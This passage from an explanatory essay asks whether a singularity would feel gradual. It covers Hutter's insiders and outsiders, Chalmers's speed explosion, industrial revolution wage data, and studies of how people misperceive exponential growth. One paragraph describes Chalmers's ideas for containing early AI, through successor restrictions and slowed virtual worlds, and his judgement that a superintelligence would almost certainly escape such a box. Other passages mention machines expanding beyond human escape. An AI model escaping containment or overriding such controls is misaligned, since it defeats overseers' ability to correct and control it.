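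Hanson and another member of the list, William Kitchen, had questioned the 1996 argument within a day. Hanson replied that computer power isn't smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the two subjective years. Kitchen objected to the two years because human designers already used computers to lay out and test new chips, so their effective speed had been rising for decades. He expected machine researchers to produce a curve much like the existing one, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

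Suppose better chips had sped up their designers in exact proportion. Each doubling of computer speed would then have taken twice as much effective work as the last. If that continued with machine researchers, bystanders would still see speed double every two calendar years, as under Moore's law. The researchers would feel progress slow, because in their own time the doublings would take 2, 4, 8 and 16 years.

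In 2008 Yudkowsky thought better computers made little difference to chip designers. He guessed that using ten-year-old machines would lengthen Intel's eighteen-month doubling time by about a month. A former Intel employee disagreed in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, estimating that design cycles sped up almost in proportion to computing power. That estimate supports Kitchen. The commenter added that chip making also required a lot of physical experiments, many of which faster computers would not speed up.

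### What Hutter's insiders and outsiders would notice

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which ever faster machines shorten the design cycle. Either could happen without the other. If each generation took two subjective years to build a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, infinitely many generations would fit into four clock years. Chalmers expected physical limits to prevent this, but thought human minds were probably nowhere near those limits.

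Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher then at the Australian National University, largely agreed with Chalmers but thought he had avoided saying what intelligence is. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter asked who would be able to notice an explosion. He distinguished insiders, who are software minds in a virtual world, from outsiders, who are biological humans that have not sped up.

The outsiders' experience depends on whether the explosion is inward or outward. In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers. For a while, outsiders can record what happens and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind as they do. Then their recording equipment becomes too slow, and they can measure only broad physical properties of the machines. The insiders have good reason to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks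 like random noise. Hutter doubted that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers, and outsiders compete with them for resources. Outsiders can flee at first, but eventually the expansion becomes too fast to escape.

Insiders' experience depends on how they use the extra computing power. If it speeds up their whole world evenly, they notice only that everything outside is slowing down. Biological humans seem slower to them, "but not dumber". If the extra power only adds more minds, no individual thinks faster, though the larger society may produce more inventions each year. Hutter concluded that insiders who speed up with their world should experience progress at a normal pace, while outsiders would soon be unable to perceive an intelligence explosion. He asked in what sense an intelligence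 explosion has happened if nobody perceives it.

This supports the claim that a singularity would feel gradual from the inside, but only if the whole world speeds up evenly. If growth comes from extra minds, it can be as abrupt for insiders as for anyone else. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled growth partly of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In his model, money buys machine researchers, whose work makes the next machines cheaper. In his main example, the number of researchers becomes infinite about eleven years after machines with the capacity of all human computer scientists become affordable. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down, but thought the scientific community was very likely to grow a hundredfold.

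Solomonoff compared the result to presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's advances within a year. He had humans in mind, but a machine researcher that thought at human speed would also face a hundred years of advances in one subjective year. It would be an insider by Hutter's definition, but no more likely to keep up than a bystander.

### When not everything speeds up

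Chalmers replied to Hutter in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he was more inclined to think both insiders and outsiders would notice something. Even an inward explosion would probably affect the outside world, and an outward one might give outsiders a brief period of contact "or alternatively, sudden death". Insiders could probably compare themselves with processes around them that had not sped up. Better algorithms would also change both how minds worked and how fast they ran.

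Waiting for processes that don't speed up could dominate an insider's life. Suppose a new chip takes three months to manufacture, however fast its designers think. A designer running at 1,024 times human speed would wait 256 subjective years for it. The University of Michigan's *What about the Singularity?* gives an example in which researchers leave a human-level machine alone in the laboratory for 72 hours. At a million times human speed, the machine has had more than 8,200 years to decide what to do next, and has most likely gone insane from boredom. A fast mind could perhaps pause itself or run more slowly while it waited, but it would then experience less time between outside changes, so they would seem faster.

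Researchers still disagree about whether these delays would limit progress. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, sceptics expect hardware research and manufacturing to hold AI back even after machines can do AI research. Forethought examines whether better software could sustain an intelligence explosion with a constant amount of hardware. Hutter thought this implausible. If he is right, slow factories would give bystanders more time to adjust but make the insiders' experience much less smooth than in Yudkowsky's example.

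Rising intelligence creates another problem for insiders. In Chalmers's example, a mind from the first generation that becomes faster but never smarter will, after forty subjective years, live among minds nearly seven times as intelligent, on whatever scale makes the 10 percent meaningful. Although the process has been steady, this mind may no longer understand what its successors are doing. To remain an insider, it would have to accept every upgrade, which raises Vinge's doubt about whether it would still be the same mind afterward.

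Hutter also questioned whether numbers on such a scale would mean much. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the program's score goes to infinity. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, since an almost perfect program gains very little from the last improvements. A finite-time singularity in a measure of intelligence may therefore result from the choice of measure.

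### Merging as a halfway house

People who merge with machines are supposed to become insiders rather than bystanders. Hutter thought such combinations would be "temporarily viable", because only the artificial part of an augmented mind could grow explosively. He expected the combination to eventually break down or the person to become, in effect, software.

If the two parts start with equal power and the artificial part doubles every year, the minimum Kurzweil expected, the brain provides about 0.1 percent of the total after ten years. If every important thought still has to pass through the brain, its speed limits the whole mind, and the person remains partly a bystander. If thoughts can bypass the brain, the artificial part can keep up, but it then does nearly all the thinking.

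Chalmers accepted this consequence. He saw four possible outcomes for humans in a world of superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, because living as inferiors alongside enormously faster machines might be unworkable. But to match the machines in the long run, he wrote, people would probably have to dispense with their "biological core entirely". He thought they might do this by replacing the brain part by part, so even the most complete form of merging could feel gradual. This argument for a smooth singularity does not apply to people unwilling to give up their brains.

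### A smooth crossing and a one-way journey

A change that seems smooth from inside is usually compared to crossing an event horizon without noticing. In *What happens to you if you fall into a black hole?*, the physicist Matt McIrvin explains why an astronaut who crosses the horizon cannot get back out. Once he is inside, the centre of the hole lies in his future, just as Monday does, so he cannot avoid it.

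The crossing is smoother at a heavier black hole. Gravity stretches the astronaut because it pulls harder on the nearer end of his body than on the farther end. Around a hole eight times as heavy as the Sun, the stretching becomes fatal about 400 kilometres from the centre, long before he reaches the horizon at 24 kilometres. He could probably cross alive if the hole had more than about 1,000 times the Sun's mass. According to the University of Maryland's *Key points from Lecture 8 of ASTR 350*, the stretching force at the horizon falls with the square of the hole's mass, so he wouldn't notice it at a supermassive one. But he can't get back out of a hole of any size, so he can't judge from a comfortable crossing whether he can return. Inside a hole of a billion solar masses, he would reach the centre within about four hours.

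Altman's "relativistic perspective", from which the singularity happens bit by bit, has the same limitation. People might feel nothing unusual as they pass the last point at which they could stop or reverse a change. To find out whether they had passed it, they would have to ask what they could still undo, such as whether a hospital could go back to working without its machines. Hutter thought a singularity might already be unavoidable because market forces and the pursuit of new technology are politically so hard to resist. He compared society to a spaceship that could in principle escape a nearby black hole but whose engines are too weak.

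Hutter also noticed that the clocks in the comparison are reversed. The falling astronaut has only a finite time left by his own watch, while the distant observer can wait forever. In a speed explosion, the bystanders have only a finite time before t*, while the insiders have an unlimited subjective future. Judged by the clocks, the bystander corresponds to the astronaut and the accelerated minds to the distant observer, and to them she seems to slow down until she stops.

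The comparison isn't exact in this form either. McIrvin explains that the astronaut only appears to slow down, because his light takes longer and longer to escape. His image also fades, and for the eight-solar-mass hole the last light from him escapes within about a hundredth of a second. The bystander's slowness is real, because she gets less and less done for each year the insiders live through. The astronaut also doesn't see the rest of the universe race towards its end, since light from the distant future can't reach him in time, whereas a bystander could see the machines speeding up, at least until she could no longer follow them.

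### What bystanders can borrow

The smoothness claim is strongest for minds that speed up along with everything around them. But nearly all the people it is meant to reassure are what Kurzweil called unenhanced observers, who still experience time at the ordinary rate. In Yudkowsky's example, the researchers live through forty years while these observers live through four. Hutter pointed out that speeding up someone's surroundings has the same effect as slowing her down. Her decisions become better informed, but less well reasoned because she has less time to think about each one.

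However, bystanders could have tools to help them. Solomonoff suggested that intelligent machines could explain each new technology in terms people understood, and predict the social effects of adopting it. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology the machines couldn't explain. Kitchen's observation about chip designers also shows that tools can make people effectively faster without changing their brains.

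Better explanations would help a great deal, but only for a while if progress kept accelerating. If machines taught so well that a person could learn in a day what used to take a year, she could keep up with research 365 times faster, which is between eight and nine doublings. If the pace of research doubled every year, she would fall behind in the ninth year instead of immediately. Machines could keep improving their explanations, but Hutter noted that the brain can absorb only so much, even through a direct connection to a computer.

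People don't need to follow everything, though. A government can regulate an industry whose technical details its ministers could never master, because institutions let people rely on specialists and check the results. This is probably the best argument that bystanders could manage, but institutions also work at the bystanders' speed. If a parliament took six months to pass a law, minds running 1,024 times faster would have 512 subjective years to prepare for it.

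Hanson proposed using familiar institutions to manage conflict between humans and machines. Chalmers reports that Hanson compared this conflict to the one between old and young, in which older people keep some of their power through laws and contracts. Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to offer much more powerful machines, or that the machines would have much reason to obey human law. He thought both would depend on the machines' values.

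In his 2010 paper, Chalmers had also suggested controlling the pace directly. People could build the first machines to place a strong negative value on creating successors, then study each generation before allowing the next. They could also run early machines in a virtual world and slow its clock while they decided what to do, which would bring the insiders closer to the bystanders' pace. Chalmers called the restriction on successors "very far from foolproof" and thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world would almost certainly succeed.

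## What history and psychology show about noticing fast change

Nobody has lived alongside minds a thousand times faster than their own, but many people have lived through rapid change at the ordinary human pace, and some recorded what they noticed. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, thinks one such change was the singularity itself. In a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010), he wrote that the singularity "has happened" and that people call it the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century. He thought it was over by the end of 1918. (In relativity, our past light cone contains every event that could already have affected us.)

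Shalizi used a checklist to support his "semi-crank pet notion" that the nineteenth century was a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to predict where it would lead. People overcame age-old limits of space and time, and embraced the fusion of humanity and machines. Markets and bureaucracies became vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which kept expanding and operated without regard for the people who made them up. Shalizi added that these systems are not intelligent as we experience intelligence, so the nineteenth century would not count as a singularity for Good or Vinge. It is still the best historical case for testing whether people notice when technology remakes their world.

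Shalizi's post does not quite support Kevin Kelly's claim that people cannot perceive such a transition from inside, because people can be thoroughly disoriented by a change they have no name for. Shalizi called the change "profoundly dis-orienting", but he thought people had failed to recognise it as the singularity, which is why science fiction still places one in the future. He borrowed Hegel's image of the owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk, to suggest that people understand an age only as it ends.

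The dates remain unsettled even in hindsight. The economist Brad DeLong, who took up Shalizi's idea, divides history since 1750 into two stages, 1750 to 1870 and 1870 to 2010. His second stage ends about ninety years after Shalizi's singularity.

### A farthing a week

British economic growth during the industrial revolution was very slow by modern standards. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) gives figures for output per head, and *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives figures for output per worker.

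| Period | Measure | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1086–1700 | Output per head, England | 0.13% | 530 years |
| 1700–1870 | Output per head, Great Britain | 0.48% | 145 years |
| 1770–1830 | Output per worker, Great Britain | just under 0.4% | about 180 years |

In the first half of the nineteenth century, output per head grew slightly more slowly than it had after the Black Death. By 1820, half a century after Arkwright and Watt patented their machines, output per worker had risen by only 15.9 percent and average real earnings by 11.6 percent. At that rate, a weekly wage of ten shillings grew by about a farthing, or a quarter of a penny, each year. The price of wheat more than doubled between 1798 and 1801, and no household could have picked out such a slow rise in wages amid price changes that large.

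Growth in British output per head did not speed up significantly during the industrial revolution. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, found two significant accelerations after the 1660s, one before the industrial revolution and one after it. They concluded that the hallmark of the industrial revolution was faster growth in industrial output. The Economics Observatory also finds no revolutionary boom in the eighteenth century, but a big one between 1660 and 1710.

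The important change was partly the absence of a disaster, which people find hard to notice. Britain's population grew by about 0.36 percent a year before 1770 and by 1.13 percent a year over the next half-century. Crafts reports that the older economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5 percent a year without a fall in wages. Based on the earlier pattern, the extra people should have reduced real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but wages rose slightly. Broadberry similarly stresses that Britain's economy came to shrink less often and less severely.

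The great economists of the early Industrial Revolution did not foresee that output per head could keep rising while the population grew rapidly. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith illustrated productivity with a workshop where ten men divided up the work of making pins, but he expected a country to reach a limit to its wealth eventually. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always press against the supply of food. David Ricardo, writing in 1817, expected the rising cost of growing food to squeeze profits until growth stopped. All three reasoned well from the history they had.

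People living through the Industrial Revolution had no growth figures to consult, because nobody yet compiled annual national accounts. Economists with far more data still disagree about the pace of growth. Crafts cites estimates of the rise in average real earnings between 1780 and 1840 that range from 12 to 46.5 percent. In 1962, two historians put the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830 at 1.3 percent a year, which Crafts now considers much too high.

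### The people who did notice

Some workers noticed the machines almost at once. In 1768 a crowd in Lancashire broke James Hargreaves's spinning jennies, eight years before Smith's book appeared. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites smashed textile machinery across the Midlands and the north of England, and Parliament made the crime punishable by death. In 1826 rioters in Lancashire destroyed more than a thousand power looms within a few days.

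The essayist Thomas Carlyle called his own time "the Mechanical Age" in "Signs of the Times" (1829), and wrote that people had become mechanical "in head and in heart, as well as in hand". His essay is a counterexample to Kelly's claim that people recognise such a change only after it is complete.

Handloom weavers had the most obvious reason to notice the change. Those who wove cotton earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806 and about 6 in the early 1830s. Food became cheaper over those years, but not nearly enough to make up for the lost wages. The number of power looms in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 in 1833, doubling every three or four years.

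The weavers knew that something had gone badly wrong, but they were less able to tell why. A weaver who blamed the power loom in 1815 would have been mostly mistaken. By 1820 weavers' pay had already fallen by more than half, when there were only about 14,000 power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers. Part of the early fall came from too many people entering the trade and from the slump after the Napoleonic Wars.

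A catastrophe of this size can easily fail to show up in an average. Suppose one worker in twenty loses two-thirds of her income over twenty years, while everyone else's income grows by 0.5 percent a year. If they all started with the same income, average income still grows by about 0.3 percent a year.

The industrial revolution therefore gives only limited support to the perception claim. A shopkeeper in a country town might have noticed little change from one year to the next, but many people closer to the machines did notice it, and some risked hanging to stop it.

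### Guessing where a series will go

Psychologists have tested a narrower ability, which is whether people can judge exponential growth when they see it. The classic experiment is by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, who in 1975 asked people to continue series of numbers and graphs by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the result in a formula. When the true series was

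y = e^(bx),

people continued it as if it were

y = (αe^(βb))^x.

Here b is the growth rate and β is the share of it that people took into account. With perfect judgement, α and β would both be 1. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. α varied from person to person but was usually 1 or a little more.

The table shows how large this error is for an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. It gives several forecasts for 1980, with α set to 1.

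| Method | Forecast for 1980 |
|---|---|
| Correct continuation | 22,026 |
| Straight line through the last two values | 613 |
| Typical intuition from numbers | about 400 |
| Typical intuition from a graph | about 180 |

By this formula, people's intuitive forecasts are less accurate than extending a straight line. A longer record doesn't seem to help, according to a later paper by the same group, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978). If that holds outside the laboratory, people won't become good at forecasting a technology just by watching it grow for longer.

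People foresee fast change better when the numbers fall than when they rise. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 21 falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, with 30 seconds for each. The best quarter of the students answered about as well as the mathematics allowed, and the median student took account of more than half the true rate. A falling series approaches zero, so its first few values already cover most of the distance. The same trend in computing can be presented as a steep rise in what a dollar buys or a steep fall in the price of a calculation, and people should find the fall easier to foresee.

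Doubling times also help people judge growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), people told the doubling time underestimated growth much less than people told the growth rate. People who follow AI through statements such as "the length doubles every seven months" may therefore forecast its progress better than people who hear annual percentages.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, warns that a seminal study of how people perceive exponential growth is seriously flawed, though researchers cite it more and more. But the general finding that people misjudge such growth doesn't rest on a single experiment. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. The participants were precise and largely unbiased when the trend was a straight line,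 but misjudged exponential curves.

### Five days in March 2020

Most of these experiments are about the future, while the perception claim is about growth that people are living through. Psychologists could study that during the COVID-19 pandemic, when known infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000 in March 2020. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of that month.

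Participants in the first study had just lived through an explosion in the number of cases, but when they guessed the total for each of the previous five days, their average answers formed nearly a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, which the psychologists link to President Trump playing down the virus. What people hear about a change may therefore affect how steep they think it was.

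The other two studies tried to correct the error. In one, a short reminder that cases were doubling every three days made people's guesses about the recent past more accurate. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Participants who worked towards that number in three-day steps gave final estimates 173 percent higher than those who estimated it directly. People seem to need to take the doublings one at a time. In both studies, the people who got help were also somewhat more willing to support social distancing.

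The first study is the most direct evidence for the perception claim, since it shows that people remembered exponential growth as gradual. But March 2020 did not feel gradual to the same people. Schools and offices closed, and many Americans could name the day their ordinary life stopped. They misjudged the growth but still noticed the sudden change in their lives, because it came from decisions that took effect on particular dates. Similarly, a person could have no idea how fast AI is improving and still remember exactly when her employer replaced her with AI.

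### Weather that stops being worth mentioning

A shifting baseline is the habit of judging what is normal by recent experience. People can miss gradual change because their standard of comparison changes with it. Writers often illustrate this with the false story that a frog will stay in slowly heated water until it boils.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in people in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week, and compared the counts with local temperatures since 1981. Some places and seasons had warmed more than others, so they could see whether people's reactions to the same temperature depended on local temperatures in recent years.

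People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and time of year. But after about five years of unusually cold weeks at the same time of year, they no longer found the cold worth mentioning. Their idea of normal weather seemed to come from what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. Remarks about unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

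Moore and colleagues applied this moving baseline to a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions stay high for the rest of the century. Temperatures rise far above a fixed baseline, but against the moving one the typical year is only slightly warmer than expected, and about a quarter of years would seem cool. This strongly supports the perception claim for a slow trend with a lot of variation around it.

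The same study gives a good reason not to infer the manageability claim from the perception claim. The researchers also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on the weather without getting any better at living with it. Altman may well be right that wonders will become routine, but if harms become routine in the same way, a calm public is poor evidence that people are coping.

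People may notice a change without posting about it on Twitter. Someone whose street floods every spring may stop posting about the floods because they are no longer news. A researcher would have to ask her whether she has noticed the trend.

### Frozen or not frozen

An experiment about a lake shows how easily the same trend can look sudden. It began in Princeton, New Jersey, where Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, learned from residents and old newspapers that people used to skate regularly on the local lake. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, reports that the lake had not frozen over for several years in a row. The town had avoided dramatic floods and fires but had lost its skating tradition.

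Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested with 799 people whether yes-or-no data makes the impact of climate change seem greater than temperature data does. In the main experiment, participants read about a fictional town with cold winters. Some then saw a graph of its average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and others saw only whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two sets of data. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, people who saw the yes-or-no data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, and people who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across the experiments, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, a modest but consistent effect.

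In a follow-up experiment, Liu and her colleagues asked about 400 people whether the pattern obviously changed at some point. Of those who saw the yes-or-no data, 73 percent said it did, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. The yes-or-no group also agreed more closely on the year. The researchers call this an "illusion" of a sudden shift, because the underlying trend was gradual.

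This bears on the no-marker claim because people may agree on a date for the singularity even if the technology improved smoothly, so their agreement wouldn't prove there had been a break. But the word "illusion" is a little unfair to the skaters, because ice either holds a person or it doesn't, and a winter without skating is a real loss even if the average temperature has risen by only a fraction of a degree.

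Much of what people care about in technology is also yes-or-no. A program passes or fails a medical examination, a mathematical problem is open or solved, and a translator has work this month or has none. People can therefore experience smooth progress in test scores as a series of sudden events. But someone who sees only a slightly better version of the same app every few months may never encounter an event that makes the change obvious.

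### Does the future look flat or vertical?

In these experiments, people who extended a series by intuition predicted much too little growth, as Kurzweil said they would. This seems to contradict Altman's claim that progress looks vertical when people look ahead.

The two descriptions apply to different tasks. People in the experiments see the record only up to the present and must extrapolate the rest themselves, whereas in Altman's picture the future part of the curve has already been calculated and drawn. It looks vertical only to people who have done the calculation or trust someone who has. An AI executive with a forecast may therefore expect steep change where most of the public expects gradual change.

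If both looked at the same technology five years later, the executive, who had expected abrupt change, might be surprised by how ordinary life still was, as Altman was in 2025, while the other person might be surprised by how much the machines could do.

Altman's description of the past as flat also comes from the plotted curve. Participants in the study by Lammers and colleagues remembered the early values as higher than they had been, so they recalled a steady climb instead of a flat line followed by a steep one. The past may look unspectacular both on the curve and in memory, but people don't remember it to scale.

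Underestimating growth makes fast growth more surprising, which is a problem for anyone who uses these experiments to support a gentle singularity. Suppose people accounted for only a fifth of the true growth rate when predicting the next year, as with Wagenaar and Sagaria's numbers. For something that doubles every ten years, they would expect growth of about 1.4 percent and get 7.2 percent, which they might not notice. For something that doubles every year, they would expect about 15 percent and get 100 percent. A shifting baseline has the opposite effect, making change less remarkable, and which effect is stronger depends largely on the speed of growth.

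### From thermometers to technology

We can apply the finding about baselines to technology by asking how much changes while someone's idea of normal catches up. The table uses an assumed delay of five years, which is within the range Moore and colleagues found for weather.

| What is growing | Growth | Now, compared with five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| British output per worker, 1770–1830 | 0.4% a year | 1.02 times |
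| World output at its usual recent pace | 3% a year | 1.16 times |
| World output in Christiano's slow takeoff | doubles in 4 years | 2.4 times |
| Computing power per dollar since 2005 | doubles every 16 months | 13 times |
| Length of software tasks AI models can do | doubles every 7 months | 380 times |

A moving baseline could easily hide the change in the first row, and perhaps the second. It seems unlikely to hide an economy more than twice the size of the one people considered normal. It could hide the changes in the last two rows only from people who have little contact with them, such as someone who uses an AI model only to write birthday greetings.

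Technology also differs from weather in other ways. Companies advertise each new model and journalists compare it with the last one, so people get regular reminders that something has changed. People can also often choose when to adopt a technology, which lets them spread the change out. But a weaver couldn't choose when her competitors adopted the power loom, and for workers in that position the comparison with weather may fit better.

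The pandemic resembled a fast takeoff in speed, but it grew at that pace for only weeks, and officials published case counts every day. A singularity would have no agreed daily count, so people might misjudge its growth even more badly than Americans misjudged the pandemic's in March 2020. A government that waited for the public to see the danger would act several doublings late.

The people in these studies were also all unenhanced, so the results are most relevant to the group Kurzweil and Vinge worried about. They don't show how growth would seem to a mind that was speeding up along with it. Even for ordinary people, the adjustment that Moore and colleagues found may have a limit. They warned that storms, fires and floods may be harder to get used to than average temperatures, and that people might react differently to heat beyond the range in their data. Likewise, getting used to a slightly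 better chatbot each year may be a poor guide to how someone would react to losing her profession.
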